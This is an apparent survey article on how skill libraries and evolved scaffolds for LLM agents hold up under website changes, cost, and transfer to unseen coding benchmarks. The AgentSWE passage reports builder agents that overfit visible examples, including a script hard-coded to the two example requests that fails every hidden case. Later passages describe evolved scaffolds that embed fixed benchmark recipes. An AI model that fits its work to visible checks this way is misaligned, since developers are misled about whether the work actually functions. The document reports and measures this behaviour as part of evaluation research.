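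| Method | Old site | Old, new look | Old, pop-up | New version | New version, new look | New version, pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 50.1 | 43.4 | 22.5 | 41.3 | 37.7 | 16.9 |
| ASI | 53.7 | 48.8 | 24.4 | 41.8 | 33.2 | 15.8 |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1 | 28.8 | 15.6 | 17.8 | 13.9 | 9.7 |
| WALT | 46.8 | 43.5 | 25.5 | 41.2 | 32.7 | 19.1 |
| Average | 46.4 | 41.1 | 22.0 | 35.5 | 29.4 | 15.4 |

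On the old site, the changed look lowers scores by 5 points on average and the pop-up lowers them by 24. Moving to the new version lowers them by 11. Averaged over the old and new versions, the agents take 8.5 steps per task normally, 9.4 with the changed look and 12.0 with the pop-up.

Chen and colleagues take the drops as evidence that skill reuse is sensitive to local conditions. That may well be true, but an agent without any skills would also have trouble with a pop-up, and might get lost in a new version of Magento. Without a no-skill baseline, we can't rule out that the skills became more useful on the new site even though every score in the table fell.

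ASI and WALT rarely called their skills. ASI averaged 0.18 skill calls per task on the old site and 0.10 on the new version. WALT averaged 0.05 on the old site and 0.08 on the new version, and it made no skill calls on WordPress, where it still solved 55 percent of the tasks. These agents did nearly all their work with ordinary clicks and typing, so skills that broke when called can explain only a small part of their losses.

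SkillWeaver used its skills much more often, between 1.1 and 1.7 times per task. Its success rate fell by about half on the new version, from 35.1 to 17.8 percent, but only 2 percent of its skill calls failed there. The problem may have been in the rest of the agent, or its functions may have run without errors but done the wrong thing, which is harder to notice than a crash.

### A stored procedure that breaks

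One of the Magento tasks is to find the number of the newest pending order. In its successful run on the original site, the ASI agent used two learned skills. The first opened the list of orders, and the second set the status filter to "pending". The agent could then read the number from the list.

The second skill relied on a drop-down list being in a particular place in the page's code. After the change in appearance, that place contained a table header, which has no options to select, so the skill's action failed with a type error. The agent kept retrying until it ran out of steps, even though the site still had both the filter and the order.

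The agent failed in a different way after the site moved to the new version of Magento. Its task was to add up the payments for the last five completed orders. On the old site, it opened the order list and found the right total in five steps. On the new one, it gave an out-of-date figure after a single action, without opening the order page. Because nothing crashed, the mistake would not have appeared in an error log.

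Chen and colleagues collected Magento tasks that the ASI agent with GPT-5 mini solved before a change to the site and failed after it. The agent used all its available steps in 9 of 10 such failures with the new look and in 26 of 29 with the pop-up. It did so in only 6 of 13 with the new version, because it more often stopped early with a wrong answer. Some of these tasks might also have failed in a second run on the unchanged site, particularly in the two smaller groups.

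Code that runs a fixed sequence of actions can also fail on a website that hasn't been redesigned. Wang and colleagues describe a flight-booking workflow that types in a city and continues to the next field. On a real site, typing "New York" may bring up a list of nearby airports, and the agent has to choose one. The stored sequence can't make that choice because it runs without checking the page between actions. A workflow written as text lets the agent check the page as it goes, but takes more steps.

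### Choosing an action that the current page allows

Chen and colleagues' remedy, MPCR, changes how the agent picks its next action but not the skill library. The model proposes two candidates, each either an ordinary action or a skill. MPCR then checks whether each candidate's target exists on the page, is visible and enabled, and isn't covered by something else. It scores each candidate based partly on these checks, and the model compares the two and chooses one. A low score doesn't rule out a candidate, since a button may be missing only because the agent hasn't scrolled down.

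To test MPCR, they froze a library learned by ASI and ran GPT-5 mini with and without the new selection step.

| Condition | ASI | ASI's library with MPCR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old site | 52.8 | 56.7 | +3.9 |
| Old site, new look | 53.0 | 57.1 | +4.1 |
| Old site, pop-up | 26.7 | 33.2 | +6.6 |
| New version | 42.8 | 43.3 | +0.5 |
| New version, new look | 34.3 | 37.2 | +2.9 |
| New version, pop-up | 17.8 | 20.0 | +2.2 |

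MPCR scores higher in all six conditions, by 3.4 points on average. With 355 tasks, a paired difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so only the largest gain, 6.6 points, is distinguishable from noise when taken alone. MPCR recovers about a quarter of the points lost to the pop-up on the old site.

MPCR helps much less with the new version of the site, where its average gain across the three conditions is 1.9 points, compared with 4.8 on the old version. Without other disturbances, ASI's score drops 10 points on the new version and MPCR's drops 13. MPCR looks more like a generally better way of choosing actions, with some extra benefit against pop-ups, than a fix for outdated skills.

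An ablation on Magento supports this reading. The agent solved 32.7 percent of tasks when it used the first proposed action without page checks. Having the model compare candidate actions, still without checks, raised this to 37.0 percent, and adding the checks raised it to 39.2 percent. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the comparison. The checks did cut skill calls from 0.68 to 0.24 per task, mostly by avoiding skills that couldn't run.

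Offering more candidates helps in some conditions and hurts in others. On the new version of Magento, going from two candidates to four raised the number of tasks solved from 21 to 26 of 114 when the pop-up was present, but lowered it from 46 to 37 when it was absent. Each figure comes from a single run. Chen and colleagues suggest offering more candidates only when the agent detects trouble, which seems sensible but is still untested.

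They also prove a result about an idealised relative of MPCR called SWOP, which estimates from a window of recent tasks which actions currently work. *Regret* is the total reward that SWOP loses compared with the best policy for each task. If *K* is the number of tasks and *V* the total amount by which the environment changes, then with high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithms,

regret ≤ *K*^(2/3) × (*V* + 1)^(1/3)

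If the site changes a few times and then stops, *V* stays fixed and the average loss per task shrinks towards zero. If it changes by the same amount after every task, *V* grows as fast as *K* and the bound no longer guarantees that the average loss shrinks. The bound also holds only if SWOP's designer knows *V* in advance and uses it to set the window.

The theorem doesn't cover MPCR itself. SWOP learns across tasks, while MPCR adapts only within a task, using the current page and the results of its latest actions. An MPCR agent that closed a pop-up in one task therefore has to work out how to close it again in the next. An obvious alternative would be to add a written skill with the instruction to close anything that covers the page.

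### Finding and repairing stale skills

If a site has changed for good, it makes more sense to repair the skill than to work around the problem on every task. Skills going out of date is usually called *skill drift*. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) presents SkillGuard, which lists what each skill needs from its environment (the skill's "contract") and checks those assumptions before the skill fails.

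For the Magento filter, a contract might require that the order page has a status filter, that the filter is a drop-down list, and that "pending" is one of its options. A new font would violate none of these conditions, so SkillGuard should not raise an alarm. The table header would violate the second, so whoever repairs the skill would know that only the selection step needs rewriting.

In the paper's experiments, a single round of repair succeeded in 78 percent of cases with information about which assumption had failed, and in 10 percent without it. SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 cases where the skill still worked, including cases designed to look like drift. Simpler probes without contracts raised false alarms 40 percent of the time. On live changes, about 86 percent of SkillGuard's alarms were correct by a conservative count.

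These figures measure how well faults are found and fixed, but not whether the repaired skill helps the agent as much as the original did. Testing that would require running tasks with the repaired skill and with no skill. A contract can also miss an assumption that nobody wrote down. The paper leaves exhaustive checks of a skill's behavior to methods that run the skill.

Waiting for errors is an even weaker safeguard. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), which studies skills tied to software releases, points out that a skill can become outdated without producing an error log that would prompt a repair. The Magento agent's out-of-date payment total is an example of this problem on a website. Detecting it requires comparing the skill's answer with a known correct one.

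Repairing a skill can also break something that worked. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) introduces a benchmark, LifecycleSkillBench, that pairs the tasks affected by each change with tasks whose requirements stayed the same. The method under test receives the old skill, the available evidence and a description of the change, and produces an updated skill. The benchmark then measures whether the updated skill works again on the affected tasks and still works on the others.

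The updated skill also becomes the starting point for the next change, so an error in one repair can persist through later ones. This sequence of changes is closer to how people maintain a library than a single repair is. LifecycleSkillBench also measures the cost of execution, which matters because an agent may try a stale skill, see that it doesn't work and finish the task without it. The success rate then stays the same, but the task takes more steps than it did when the skill worked.

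### Cost beside success

Skills add to the cost of a run even when they work. The agent has to read them, and an online method also uses a model to judge each attempt, write new skills and check them. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) counts the tokens used in all of these steps. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and they largely determine what a run costs.

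One study compared a plain agent with three methods that add skills or memory, AWM, ASI and ReasoningBank (which stores lessons from successes and failures), on 655 WebArena tasks. These methods were allowed up to 10 steps per task. The plain agent was allowed up to 15, because it could use the tokens it saved by going without skills or memory for more actions. The table shows averages over three runs, and its last column divides the tokens per task by the success rate.

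| Model | Agent | Success rate (%) | Thousand tokens per task | Thousand tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Plain, 15 steps | 44.8 | 73.6 | 164 |
| | AWM | 39.3 | 99.3 | 252 |
| | ASI | 41.0 | 107.3 | 262 |
| | ReasoningBank | 39.3 | 82.6 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Plain, 15 steps | 32.7 | 90.2 | 276 |
| | AWM | 27.0 | 88.5 | 328 |
| | ASI | 29.0 | 99.8 | 344 |
| | ReasoningBank | 24.6 | 81.0 | 330 |
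| Qwen 3.6-27B | Plain, 15 steps | 42.1 | 95.5 | 227 |
| | AWM | 38.0 | 115.0 | 303 |
| | ASI | 40.2 | 125.8 | 313 |
| | ReasoningBank | 37.0 | 101.9 | 275 |

The plain agent has the highest success rate and the lowest cost per solved task with all three models. Its lead over ASI with Qwen is only 2 points and could be chance, but its leads over AWM are 4 to 6 points. On 33 types of office task in WorkArena, which were run only with Qwen, the plain agent and ReasoningBank tied at 55.6 percent. AWM reached 53.5 percent and used slightly fewer tokens than the plain agent.

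Hajimiri and colleagues show that a developer with a fixed budget could have spent it better on a longer attempt than on stored workflows. Their comparison doesn't show that the workflows were useless, because the plain agent had more steps and a filter that removed duplicate text from web pages. The filter would presumably have helped the other agents too.

The closest result was on WebArena's forum tasks with Gemini, where AWM and the plain agent both scored 47.5 percent. When Hajimiri and colleagues raised the plain agent's step limit further, it scored higher than AWM and still used fewer tokens up to a limit of 25 steps. A comparison with a plain agent limited to 10 steps would have overstated the benefit of AWM.

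Chen and colleagues report that MPCR takes about as many steps as ASI, but each step includes an additional model call to compare the candidates, so counting steps understates how much computation MPCR uses. Their randomised control, which kept the page checks but chose between candidates at random, solved only 8.1 percent of the Magento tasks. This shows that the content of the model's comparison matters, but not that the benefit justifies the extra model calls.

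A frozen library is different because it is built only once. Suppose that building one takes 600,000 tokens and that it saves 10,000 tokens on every task. It takes 60 tasks to save as many tokens as were used to build it. If the site changes after 40 tasks and the skills stop working, building the library will have used 200,000 more tokens than it saved, even though every skill worked until then.

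## Coding tasks: unseen benchmarks for skills and for scaffolds

Many coding benchmarks have the same interface, a terminal where the agent types commands and reads the output, whether it is fixing a bug or installing a package. Researchers can therefore move an agent to a new coding benchmark without translating its skill library, a step that Huang and colleagues had to take for their robots.

Three things might carry over to unseen coding tasks: the ability to write skills, the skills themselves, and scaffolds. A small model that practised writing skills on two coding benchmarks also wrote useful ones for a third, but it wrote them from the third benchmark's own test tasks. Ready-made public skills added only 0.3 points on average. When agents built entire scaffolds for other agents, a high score on the visible examples did not predict the score on new cases.

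### A model that learns to write skills

In *CODESKILL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to manage the skill library of a separate coding agent, whose own model never changes. The small model reads trajectories, then either writes a new skill, revises an old one or does nothing. It then decides whether to add each new or revised skill to the library, merge it with a similar one or drop it.

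The agent receives some skills at the start of a task and others only when an event such as an error message occurs. One event-driven skill is for Java builds that fail because a test archive is missing. It includes a warning against rerunning the install command with tests skipped, because skipping them often prevents the build from creating the archive.

The small model first imitates examples from GPT-5.4-mini and then trains with GRPO. The reward for a skill is

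reward = 0.25 × quality + use × (score with the skill − average score without it)

A judge model rates the skill's quality and how closely the agent followed it ("use"), both from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent solves a task in one of four runs without the skill and then solves it with the skill, a difference of 0.75. If the quality is 0.8 and the agent followed the skill completely, the reward is 0.95. If the agent ignored the skill, the reward is only 0.2, because a skill gets no credit for a success it did not contribute to.

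The training tasks came mainly from EnvBench, where the agent has to get a public code repository to build and run, and SWE-bench Verified, where it fixes real bugs in public repositories. Li and colleagues set aside 150 tasks from each for testing. They used Terminal-Bench 2, a varied set of command-line tasks, only for testing. The table shows how many tasks the agent solved. The Terminal-Bench percentages correspond to a total of 85 tasks, although the benchmark has 89.

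| Coding model | Source of the skills | EnvBench (of 150) | SWE-bench Verified (of 150) | Terminal-Bench 2 (of 85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | No skills | 32 | 86 | 22 |
| | Small model before training | 35 | 88 | 21 |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | 44 | 97 | 24 |
| | CODESKILL | 49 | 102 | 31 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No skills | 19 | 70 | 17 |
| | Small model before training | 27 | 76 | 20 |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 85 | 18 |
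| | CODESKILL | 35 | 84 | 25 |

With the Qwen coding model, CODESKILL raised the success rate by about 11 points on all three benchmarks: from 21.3 to 32.7 percent on EnvBench, from 57.3 to 68.0 on SWE-bench Verified and from 25.9 to 36.5 on Terminal-Bench 2. The small model had trained only with the Qwen agent, but its skills also raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate by 9 to 11 points. On Terminal-Bench 2, each agent's gain is about twice its standard error if the pairing is typical.

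### Where the Terminal-Bench skills came from

The skills used on each benchmark, including Terminal-Bench 2, came from that benchmark's own test tasks, so these gains don't show transfer between benchmarks. Before the final test, the agent went through all the test tasks twice. The small model wrote skills from the first pass and revised them after the second. On each task in the final run, the agent could use only skills derived from other test tasks in the same benchmark.

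The ability to write skills did carry over. The right baseline is the same small model before training, put through the same two passes. With the Qwen coding model, training the skill writer added 9.3 points on EnvBench, 9.3 on SWE-bench Verified and 11.8 on Terminal-Bench 2. With GPT-5.4-mini, it added 5.3, 5.3 and 5.9. So the benefit of the training seems to carry over in full.

This apparently required the reinforcement learning. After the imitation stage alone, the small model's skills were already better on the training benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench 2 the agent solved the same number of tasks as with skills from the untrained writer (21 with Qwen and 20 with GPT-5.4-mini).

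Li and colleagues did not test whether the skills themselves carry over. They could have done so by freezing the library from EnvBench and SWE-bench Verified and giving it to the agent on Terminal-Bench 2.

Learning from test tasks can produce a gain of this size without a specially trained skill writer. In *Evo-Harness* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 updated a skill library after each batch of test tasks, using lessons from its failures. With these skills, the model solved 65 of 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2, up from 56 without skills, and 201 of 300 on SWE-bench Lite, up from 191. Like the online version of AWM, this method learns during the test, so its gains aren't evidence of transfer.

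### SkillComposer and repeated attempts

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillComposer*, tested their skill writer on a different kind of task from those it was trained on. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to create a skill from one attempt, merge two similar skills, and improve a skill after a new attempt. They used only training examples where the resulting skill raised the agent's success rate by at least 40 percentage points. The examples came from programming problems and synthetic retail customer-service tasks. The unseen benchmark was AppWorld, where the agent operates everyday apps through their programming interfaces.

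On AppWorld, a small agent scored 55.2 percent without skills, 57.1 percent with skills from the untrained writer and 57.7 percent with skills from the trained one. Training the writer therefore accounted for only 0.6 points of the 2.5-point gain.

Even the 2.5 points may have little to do with skills. The writer creates a skill from an attempt at the test task itself, the agent tries the same task again with that skill, and the writer then revises the skill. Zhang and colleagues report the best round, which they could identify only from the test scores. An agent with several attempts and no skills might have improved just as much, but they didn't test one on AppWorld.

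On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, five rounds of writing and revising a skill scored 73.7 percent, compared with 69.7 percent for five independent attempts. This is better evidence that a skill can help an agent retry a problem, but each skill was written for the problem it was used on.

Their frozen library is more informative about transfer. They built it from 500 programming problems and tested it on LiveCodeBench. The score fell from 56.6 to 54.7 percent with the small agent and from 79.7 to 78.0 percent with a larger one. These losses could easily be due to chance, since the test set, judging by the percentages, probably had only 175 problems. Another table in the paper gives 59.0 percent for what looks like nearly the same setup with the small agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 500 problems covered too little of what LiveCodeBench requires.

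The ability to write skills again carried over better than the skills themselves. With the larger agent, using skills from the untrained writer gave a score of 81.4 percent on LiveCodeBench. Training the writer only on customer-service tasks raised the score to 82.9 percent, and training it only on code raised it to 84.0 percent. If these small differences are real, training on customer service gave more than half the improvement that training on code did.

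### Ninety-eight public skills

Agents can also use skills that others have published. One website listed more than 1.5 million in September 2026. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public software skills on subjects such as testing, deployment and databases.

The researchers paired each skill with a real GitHub repository and had a language model write ten tasks that called for the skill. Agents then attempted each task with and without the skill. The researchers loaded it explicitly, so the agents did not have to find it themselves. These conditions are about as favourable to a skill as possible, since every task was designed around the skill's stated purpose.

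The average share of checks passed rose from 76.6 percent without the skill to 76.9 percent with it, across four combinations of two scaffolds and three models. The score was identical with and without the skill in 69 percent of the 3,920 pairs. The tasks were not simply too easy, because the agent failed some checks both times in about half of these identical pairs.

Han and colleagues classify four skills as helpful, two as harmful and 92 as having no significant effect. But with 98 tests at the 5 percent level, chance alone would produce about five significant results, and they found six. Ten tasks per skill are also too few to detect a modest benefit, so some of the 92 may well be worth installing.

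Two of the six skills have large effects, each in the same direction across all four combinations. A skill for Viper, a library that reads configuration settings, raised the share of checks passed from 59.6 to 77.3 percent. All 40 runs with the skill used Viper, compared with 20 of the 40 without it. In the 20 runs that didn't use Viper, the agent often wrote its own configuration loader, which passed the agent's tests but not the benchmark's. A skill on asynchronous programming in Python lowered the share of checks passed from 83.2 to 66.2 percent.

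A skill can lower an agent's score because it resembles the task too closely. In one case, the agent had to write four workflow files in a folder called "ci". Its skill contained a template for almost exactly this kind of file, but with a different location in the first line. The agent copied the whole template, including the location, and failed 14 of 16 checks, all of which it had passed without the skill. Of the 118 pairs where a skill lowered the score by at least 50 points, 39 involved files that were missing or in the wrong place only when the agent had the skill.

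Han and colleagues conclude that a skill's value depends on the model and scaffold. They note that, with the same model, 40 of the 98 skills helped in one scaffold and hurt in the other. That is weak evidence, because random variation would produce many such reversals even if no skill had any effect. A skill for Vitest, a JavaScript testing tool, is better evidence. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent installed the necessary tools in four of ten runs without the skill and in all ten with it, and its score rose by 41 points. The other combinations of model and scaffold nearly always installed the tools without the skill, so it had little to improve.

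### Agents that build agents

A skill is only one part of a scaffold, and coding agents can now write the other parts too. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 25 tasks that involve building or improving agents. In ten Creation tasks, the coding agent (the "builder") starts with an empty folder and a written requirement for an agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In ten Editing tasks, the builder adds a feature to an existing agent. In five Optimization tasks, it tries to raise an existing agent's benchmark score.

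For Creation and Editing, the builder sees two example cases and can submit versions of its work to get scores and feedback on them. The researchers then freeze the result and run it on six hidden cases. A model grades each run from 0 to 100 against a rubric based on the requirement.

Five models each attempted the ten Creation tasks, for a total of 50 attempts. The average score on the hidden cases was 11.2, and 20 attempts scored zero. Eleven attempts had reached at least 90 on the examples by the end of development, but they averaged only 9.9 on the hidden cases, compared with about 11.6 for the other 39. The customer therefore could not use a builder's score on the examples to predict its score on the hidden cases.

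Many of the low scores come from agents that crashed or never finished. Wang and colleagues have records of 270 hidden-case runs from the Creation tasks. The agent stopped with an error in 139 of them, ran out of time in 15, and failed another basic check in three. All 157 of these runs scored zero, and nearly half of them crashed within the first second.

Other agents work only on the examples. The database agent that Qwen3.6 built is a 2,073-line script that never calls a language model. The script searches for phrases from the two example requests and runs queries written for those requests. It scored 96 on the examples and failed all six hidden cases, five of them with the message "Unknown case type: None".

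Those five failures are logged as crashes, but they happened because the builder had fitted its solution to the examples. The two causes therefore overlap, so the 9.9 average can't be divided neatly between them. Wang and colleagues counted fitted solutions only for the other kinds of job. They found them in 13 of the 33 Editing attempts that delivered anything and in 14 of the 25 Optimization attempts.

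Reading the code would not have exposed the failures. A model that reviewed the Creation agents without running them gave an average score of 44.2 to those that scored zero on the hidden cases and 45.8 to the rest. These averages exclude Qwen3.6, which did worst on both measures.

Some of the drop from 90 to 9.9 reflects a harder test rather than overfitting, because the hidden cases are designed to cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out. Creation also has no baseline to subtract. The Optimization tasks allow a better comparison because the visible and hidden cases come from the same pool and the original agent provides a baseline. The builders' changes gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones, for a retention of −11.3.

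Luck accounts for part of that loss, since the evaluation kept the best of up to five versions from each builder, based on as few as ten visible cases. But some changes did make the agents worse. On four of the benchmarks combined, the new agents did better than the originals on 79 hidden cases and worse on 109. On the fifth, a web research benchmark called BrowseComp, they did better on 96 and worse on 16.

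On PinchBench, a set of office and productivity tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro built something very close to a skill library. It wrote a playbook for each category of visible task and had the agent choose one by keyword. This raised the score on the visible tasks by 59.4 points but lowered it on the hidden ones by 15.1, one of the larger losses.

### Evolved scaffolds on a second benchmark

A program can evolve a scaffold by repeatedly running the agent on training tasks and changing the scaffold in response to failures. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether scaffolds evolved this way carry over to another benchmark. They evolved scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, froze them and tested them on the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, with three runs per task.

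TransHarness compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and writes a rule with a trigger and advice, like CODESKILL's event-driven skills. One draft rule had the agent run the existing tests and fix any failures. A reviewing model narrowed it to failures caused by the agent's own change, because a good attempt might leave unrelated failures alone.

TransHarness then checks each rule against attempts at other tasks. It discards rules that fire almost everywhere and rules that fire more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. A separate review removes rules that depend on the solution to the original task.

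The table compares TransHarness with three other methods on DeepSWE. All four used the same model, starting scaffold and training attempts. "Recovered" is the points gained on attempts that failed with the original scaffold, and "lost" is the points lost on attempts that succeeded with it.

| Scaffold | Score (%) | Recovered | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.2 | – | – |
| Meta-Harness | 69.0 | 12.7 | 16.8 |
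| Self-Harness | 73.5 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| RRSI | 73.5 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| TransHarness | 76.4 | 13.0 | 9.7 |

Meta-Harness had improved the agent on the SWE-bench Pro tasks but made it worse on DeepSWE, which is negative transfer. All four methods recovered about the same number of failures, and they differ mainly in how many successes they lost. Xia and colleagues express this as

change in score = (1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *q*

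where *p* is the original success rate, *r* the share of failures recovered and *q* the share of successes lost. With *p* at 73 percent, losing 1 percent of the successes costs as much as recovering 2.7 percent of the failures gains. Good agents therefore have more to lose from bad advice, and the same should be true of skills.

Some of the recoveries and losses are variation between runs, and would appear if the original scaffold ran twice. Even if all 339 pairs of runs were independent, the standard error of TransHarness's 3.2-point gain would be about 2.6 points. The better evidence is that TransHarness raised the score by 1.1 to 7.9 points in all twelve combinations of three models, two benchmarks and two scaffolds per benchmark.

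The effect also depended on the number of training tasks. With rules from 25 or 50 tasks, TransHarness lowered the DeepSWE score by 3.2 and 2.4 points respectively. With 75 tasks it raised the score by 1.2 points, and with 100 by 3.2. Someone who evolved a scaffold on a few dozen tasks and never tried it elsewhere could easily miss that it lowered scores on other tasks.

*Harmony Harness* (2026) reduces this risk by storing general changes separately from those meant for one benchmark, and using only the general ones elsewhere. Scaffolds evolved on one of two secure-coding benchmarks were tested on the other. The Harmony scaffolds raised the score from 42.9 to 57.1 percent on BaxBench and from 46.7 to 70.0 percent on SecRepoBench, while the Meta-Harness scaffolds lowered both. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 28 and 30 tasks, in which case Meta-Harness's losses amount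 to one task on BaxBench and three on SecRepoBench. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) instead draws every training batch from five benchmarks, so that a change has to work on all of them.

Evolving a scaffold can also be less effective than making repeated attempts with the model. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared evolution with making five attempts at each task and letting the model choose the best. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, three models averaged 68.2 percent with the original scaffold, 67.4 percent with an evolved one and 72.3 percent with five attempts. The evolved scaffold scored lowest even though it had been evolved on the same tasks used in the test.

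### Tasks the model may already know

Researchers can keep a benchmark out of skill learning, but they usually can't keep it out of the underlying model's training data. The issues in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 public Python repositories, and the benchmark dates from 2024, so the fixes were public long before the models in these experiments were released. The coding agent's model may therefore have been trained on the test issues and their fixes, even though those issues were new to CODESKILL's skill writer. Li and colleagues also split the issues at random, so most of the test issues probably come from repositories that the skill writer had already worked on.

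Subtracting the no-skill baseline removes only part of this problem, because an agent that has memorized a fix can use it with or without a skill. A skill still has less room to help on tasks whose fixes the agent has memorized, which can hide a real benefit. And if the model that writes the skills has memorized the benchmark, the library can include answers that didn't come from the training tasks.

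*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) presents evidence of this second problem on ALFWorld, the household benchmark. The researchers kept several task types out of the evolution process, and the evolved scaffolds still scored nearly perfectly on the test set. But many scaffolds contained fixed recipes for the benchmark's tasks, and the most extreme ones no longer called a language model. The paper attributes 89 percent of the average gain to overfitting. A likely explanation is that the strong model that wrote the scaffolds already had knowledge of ALFWorld, so it could write recipes for the held-out task types.

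The same thing could happen on SWE-bench, where the answers are public code. A held-out test would not detect it, because the knowledge would come from the model's original training, not from the tasks used to write the skills.

New tasks are a partial solution. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), experts wrote tasks based on open-source projects, so a model's training data may include the code but is much less likely to include the answers. DeepSWE also uses original tasks, so TransHarness's gains there are less likely to come from memorized fixes.

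However, familiarity doesn't guarantee success. Wang and colleagues based each Creation task in AgentSWE on an existing open-source agent. The builders' models may well have seen that agent's code in training, but the builders still scored very low.

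## Six learning methods on six benchmarks with the same split

Papers on skill learning usually test a new method with their own model, tasks and split, so the gains are hard to compare across methods. Piao and colleagues gave six methods the same model, agent and tasks, and measured how much of each training gain remained on new tasks. Among skills that improved the training score, the gain averaged 8.4 points in training and 4.5 on the test tasks.

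The new tasks were always of the same type as the tasks the skills were learned from. A skill learned on spreadsheet tasks, for example, was tested on other spreadsheet tasks and never on fixing a bug in a program. A skill that fails this test is unlikely to help with a different type of task, but passing doesn't show that it will.

### One model, one agent and one split

Every method used Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open coding model, both to solve tasks and to write skills. Each method was allowed at most 20 rounds of practice and could use validation tasks to choose between versions of a skill. The test tasks were withheld until every method's final skill was frozen.

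- One-shot LLM Skill has the model write a skill once and never revises it.
- SkillGen compares successful attempts with failed ones and refines a single skill.
- Trace2Skill draws lessons from many attempts in parallel and merges them, removing duplicates and conflicts.
- SkillOpt makes small edits to one compact document and keeps an edit only if it passes a validation check.
- EvoSkill diagnoses failures and creates or edits one skill at a time in a collection of folders.
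- GEPA, a general method for improving prompts, rewrites text after reviewing trajectories and keeps several competing versions.

The table lists the six benchmarks. R is a programming language for statistics.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Training / validation / test tasks | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Edits spreadsheets | 40 / 20 / 40 | Tasks, with familiar types of operation |
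| RBioBench Clinical | Analyses clinical-trial data in R | 40 / 20 / 17 | Tasks, with some familiar software packages |
| RBioBench Omics | Analyses genetic and other molecular data in R | Same as Clinical / 23 | Tasks, with some familiar software packages |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes bugs in real software | 40 / 20 / 40 | Code repositories |
| HealthBench | Answers clinicians' questions using a literature search | 40 / 20 / 40 | Medical specialties |
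| SciVisAgentBench | Makes scientific visualizations | 66 / 21 / 20 | Families of data |

HealthBench and SciVisAgentBench give each task a graded score, and the other four count the tasks solved. Because the two RBioBench benchmarks share training tasks, each method produced one skill for both. The study's "36 final skills" are therefore 30 different skills with 36 test scores.

### How much of the gain carried over

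Each cell below gives the training gain and then the test gain, in points above or below the agent without a skill.

| Method | Spreadsheet | RBio Clinical | RBio Omics | SWE-bench | HealthBench | SciVis | Average test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | +10.0 → +5.0 | 0.0 → +5.9 | 0.0 → −4.3 | +7.5 → +2.5 | +4.3 → +4.7 | −0.8 → −0.7 | +2.2 |
| SkillGen | +12.5 → +5.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → −4.3 | +7.5 → +5.0 | +6.8 → +6.9 | 0.0 → +3.1 | +2.6 |
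| Trace2Skill | +12.5 → +10.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | +2.5 → −2.5 | +5.6 → +5.8 | −0.2 → −3.5 | +1.6 |
| SkillOpt | +25.0 → +12.5 | −27.5 → 0.0 | −27.5 → −13.0 | +10.0 → +7.5 | +10.0 → +8.0 | −1.3 → +1.4 | +2.7 |
| EvoSkill | +17.5 → +2.5 | +2.5 → +5.9 | +2.5 → 0.0 | +10.0 → +5.0 | +9.3 → +8.5 | −0.8 → −2.1 | +3.3 |
| GEPA | +5.0 → −7.5 | −2.5 → −5.9 | −2.5 → −13.0 | +7.5 → +2.5 | +7.1 → +6.2 | +0.4 → +0.6 | −2.9 |

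Of the 36 results, 21 show a training gain. Five of the 21 keep the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 keep part of it and three keep none. Retention ranges from +3.4 points for EvoSkill on RBioBench Clinical to −15.0 points for EvoSkill on SpreadsheetBench.

The five successes are less impressive than they sound. EvoSkill solved one extra task in training and one in the test. Its +3.4 is the difference between the 5.9 points a task is worth in the test, which has only 17 tasks, and the 2.5 points a task is worth in training. GEPA's gains on SciVisAgentBench were 0.4 and 0.6 points. The other three successes are on HealthBench, where the training and test gains differ by no more than half a point.

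HealthBench was also the only benchmark where every skill helped, even though its test questions came from new medical specialties. The largest losses were on SpreadsheetBench, where the types of operation were familiar. Scores with skills fell there by 17.5 to 30 points from training to test, though the agent's score without a skill also fell by 15. Six benchmarks are too few to show whether the distance between training and test tasks explains the losses, as Piao and colleagues say.

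Ten of the 36 test scores are below the no-skill baseline. Overfitting to the training tasks can explain at most two of them, because in the other eight cases the skill hadn't raised the training score either. A developer who compared the training scores with the baseline would have had no reason to install those eight skills. In the most extreme case, the agent solved 6 of the 40 RBioBench training tasks with SkillOpt's skill and 17 without it.

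The one-shot skill did about as well as the skills learned through practice. Its average test gain was 2.2 points, compared with 1.5 for the five self-evolving methods.

### Small test sets and a single model

None of the individual retention figures is reliable, because each comes from only 17 to 40 test tasks. The largest, −15.0 on SpreadsheetBench, has a standard error of about 11 points. All twelve skills on SpreadsheetBench and SWE-bench gained in training and lost part of the gain in the test, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the six skills on each benchmark share a baseline. If the agent without a skill failed two of a benchmark's 40 training tasks by bad luck, all six training gains on that benchmark are 5 points too high.

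The SWE-bench test set is even less informative than its size suggests, because its 40 tasks come from only two repositories.

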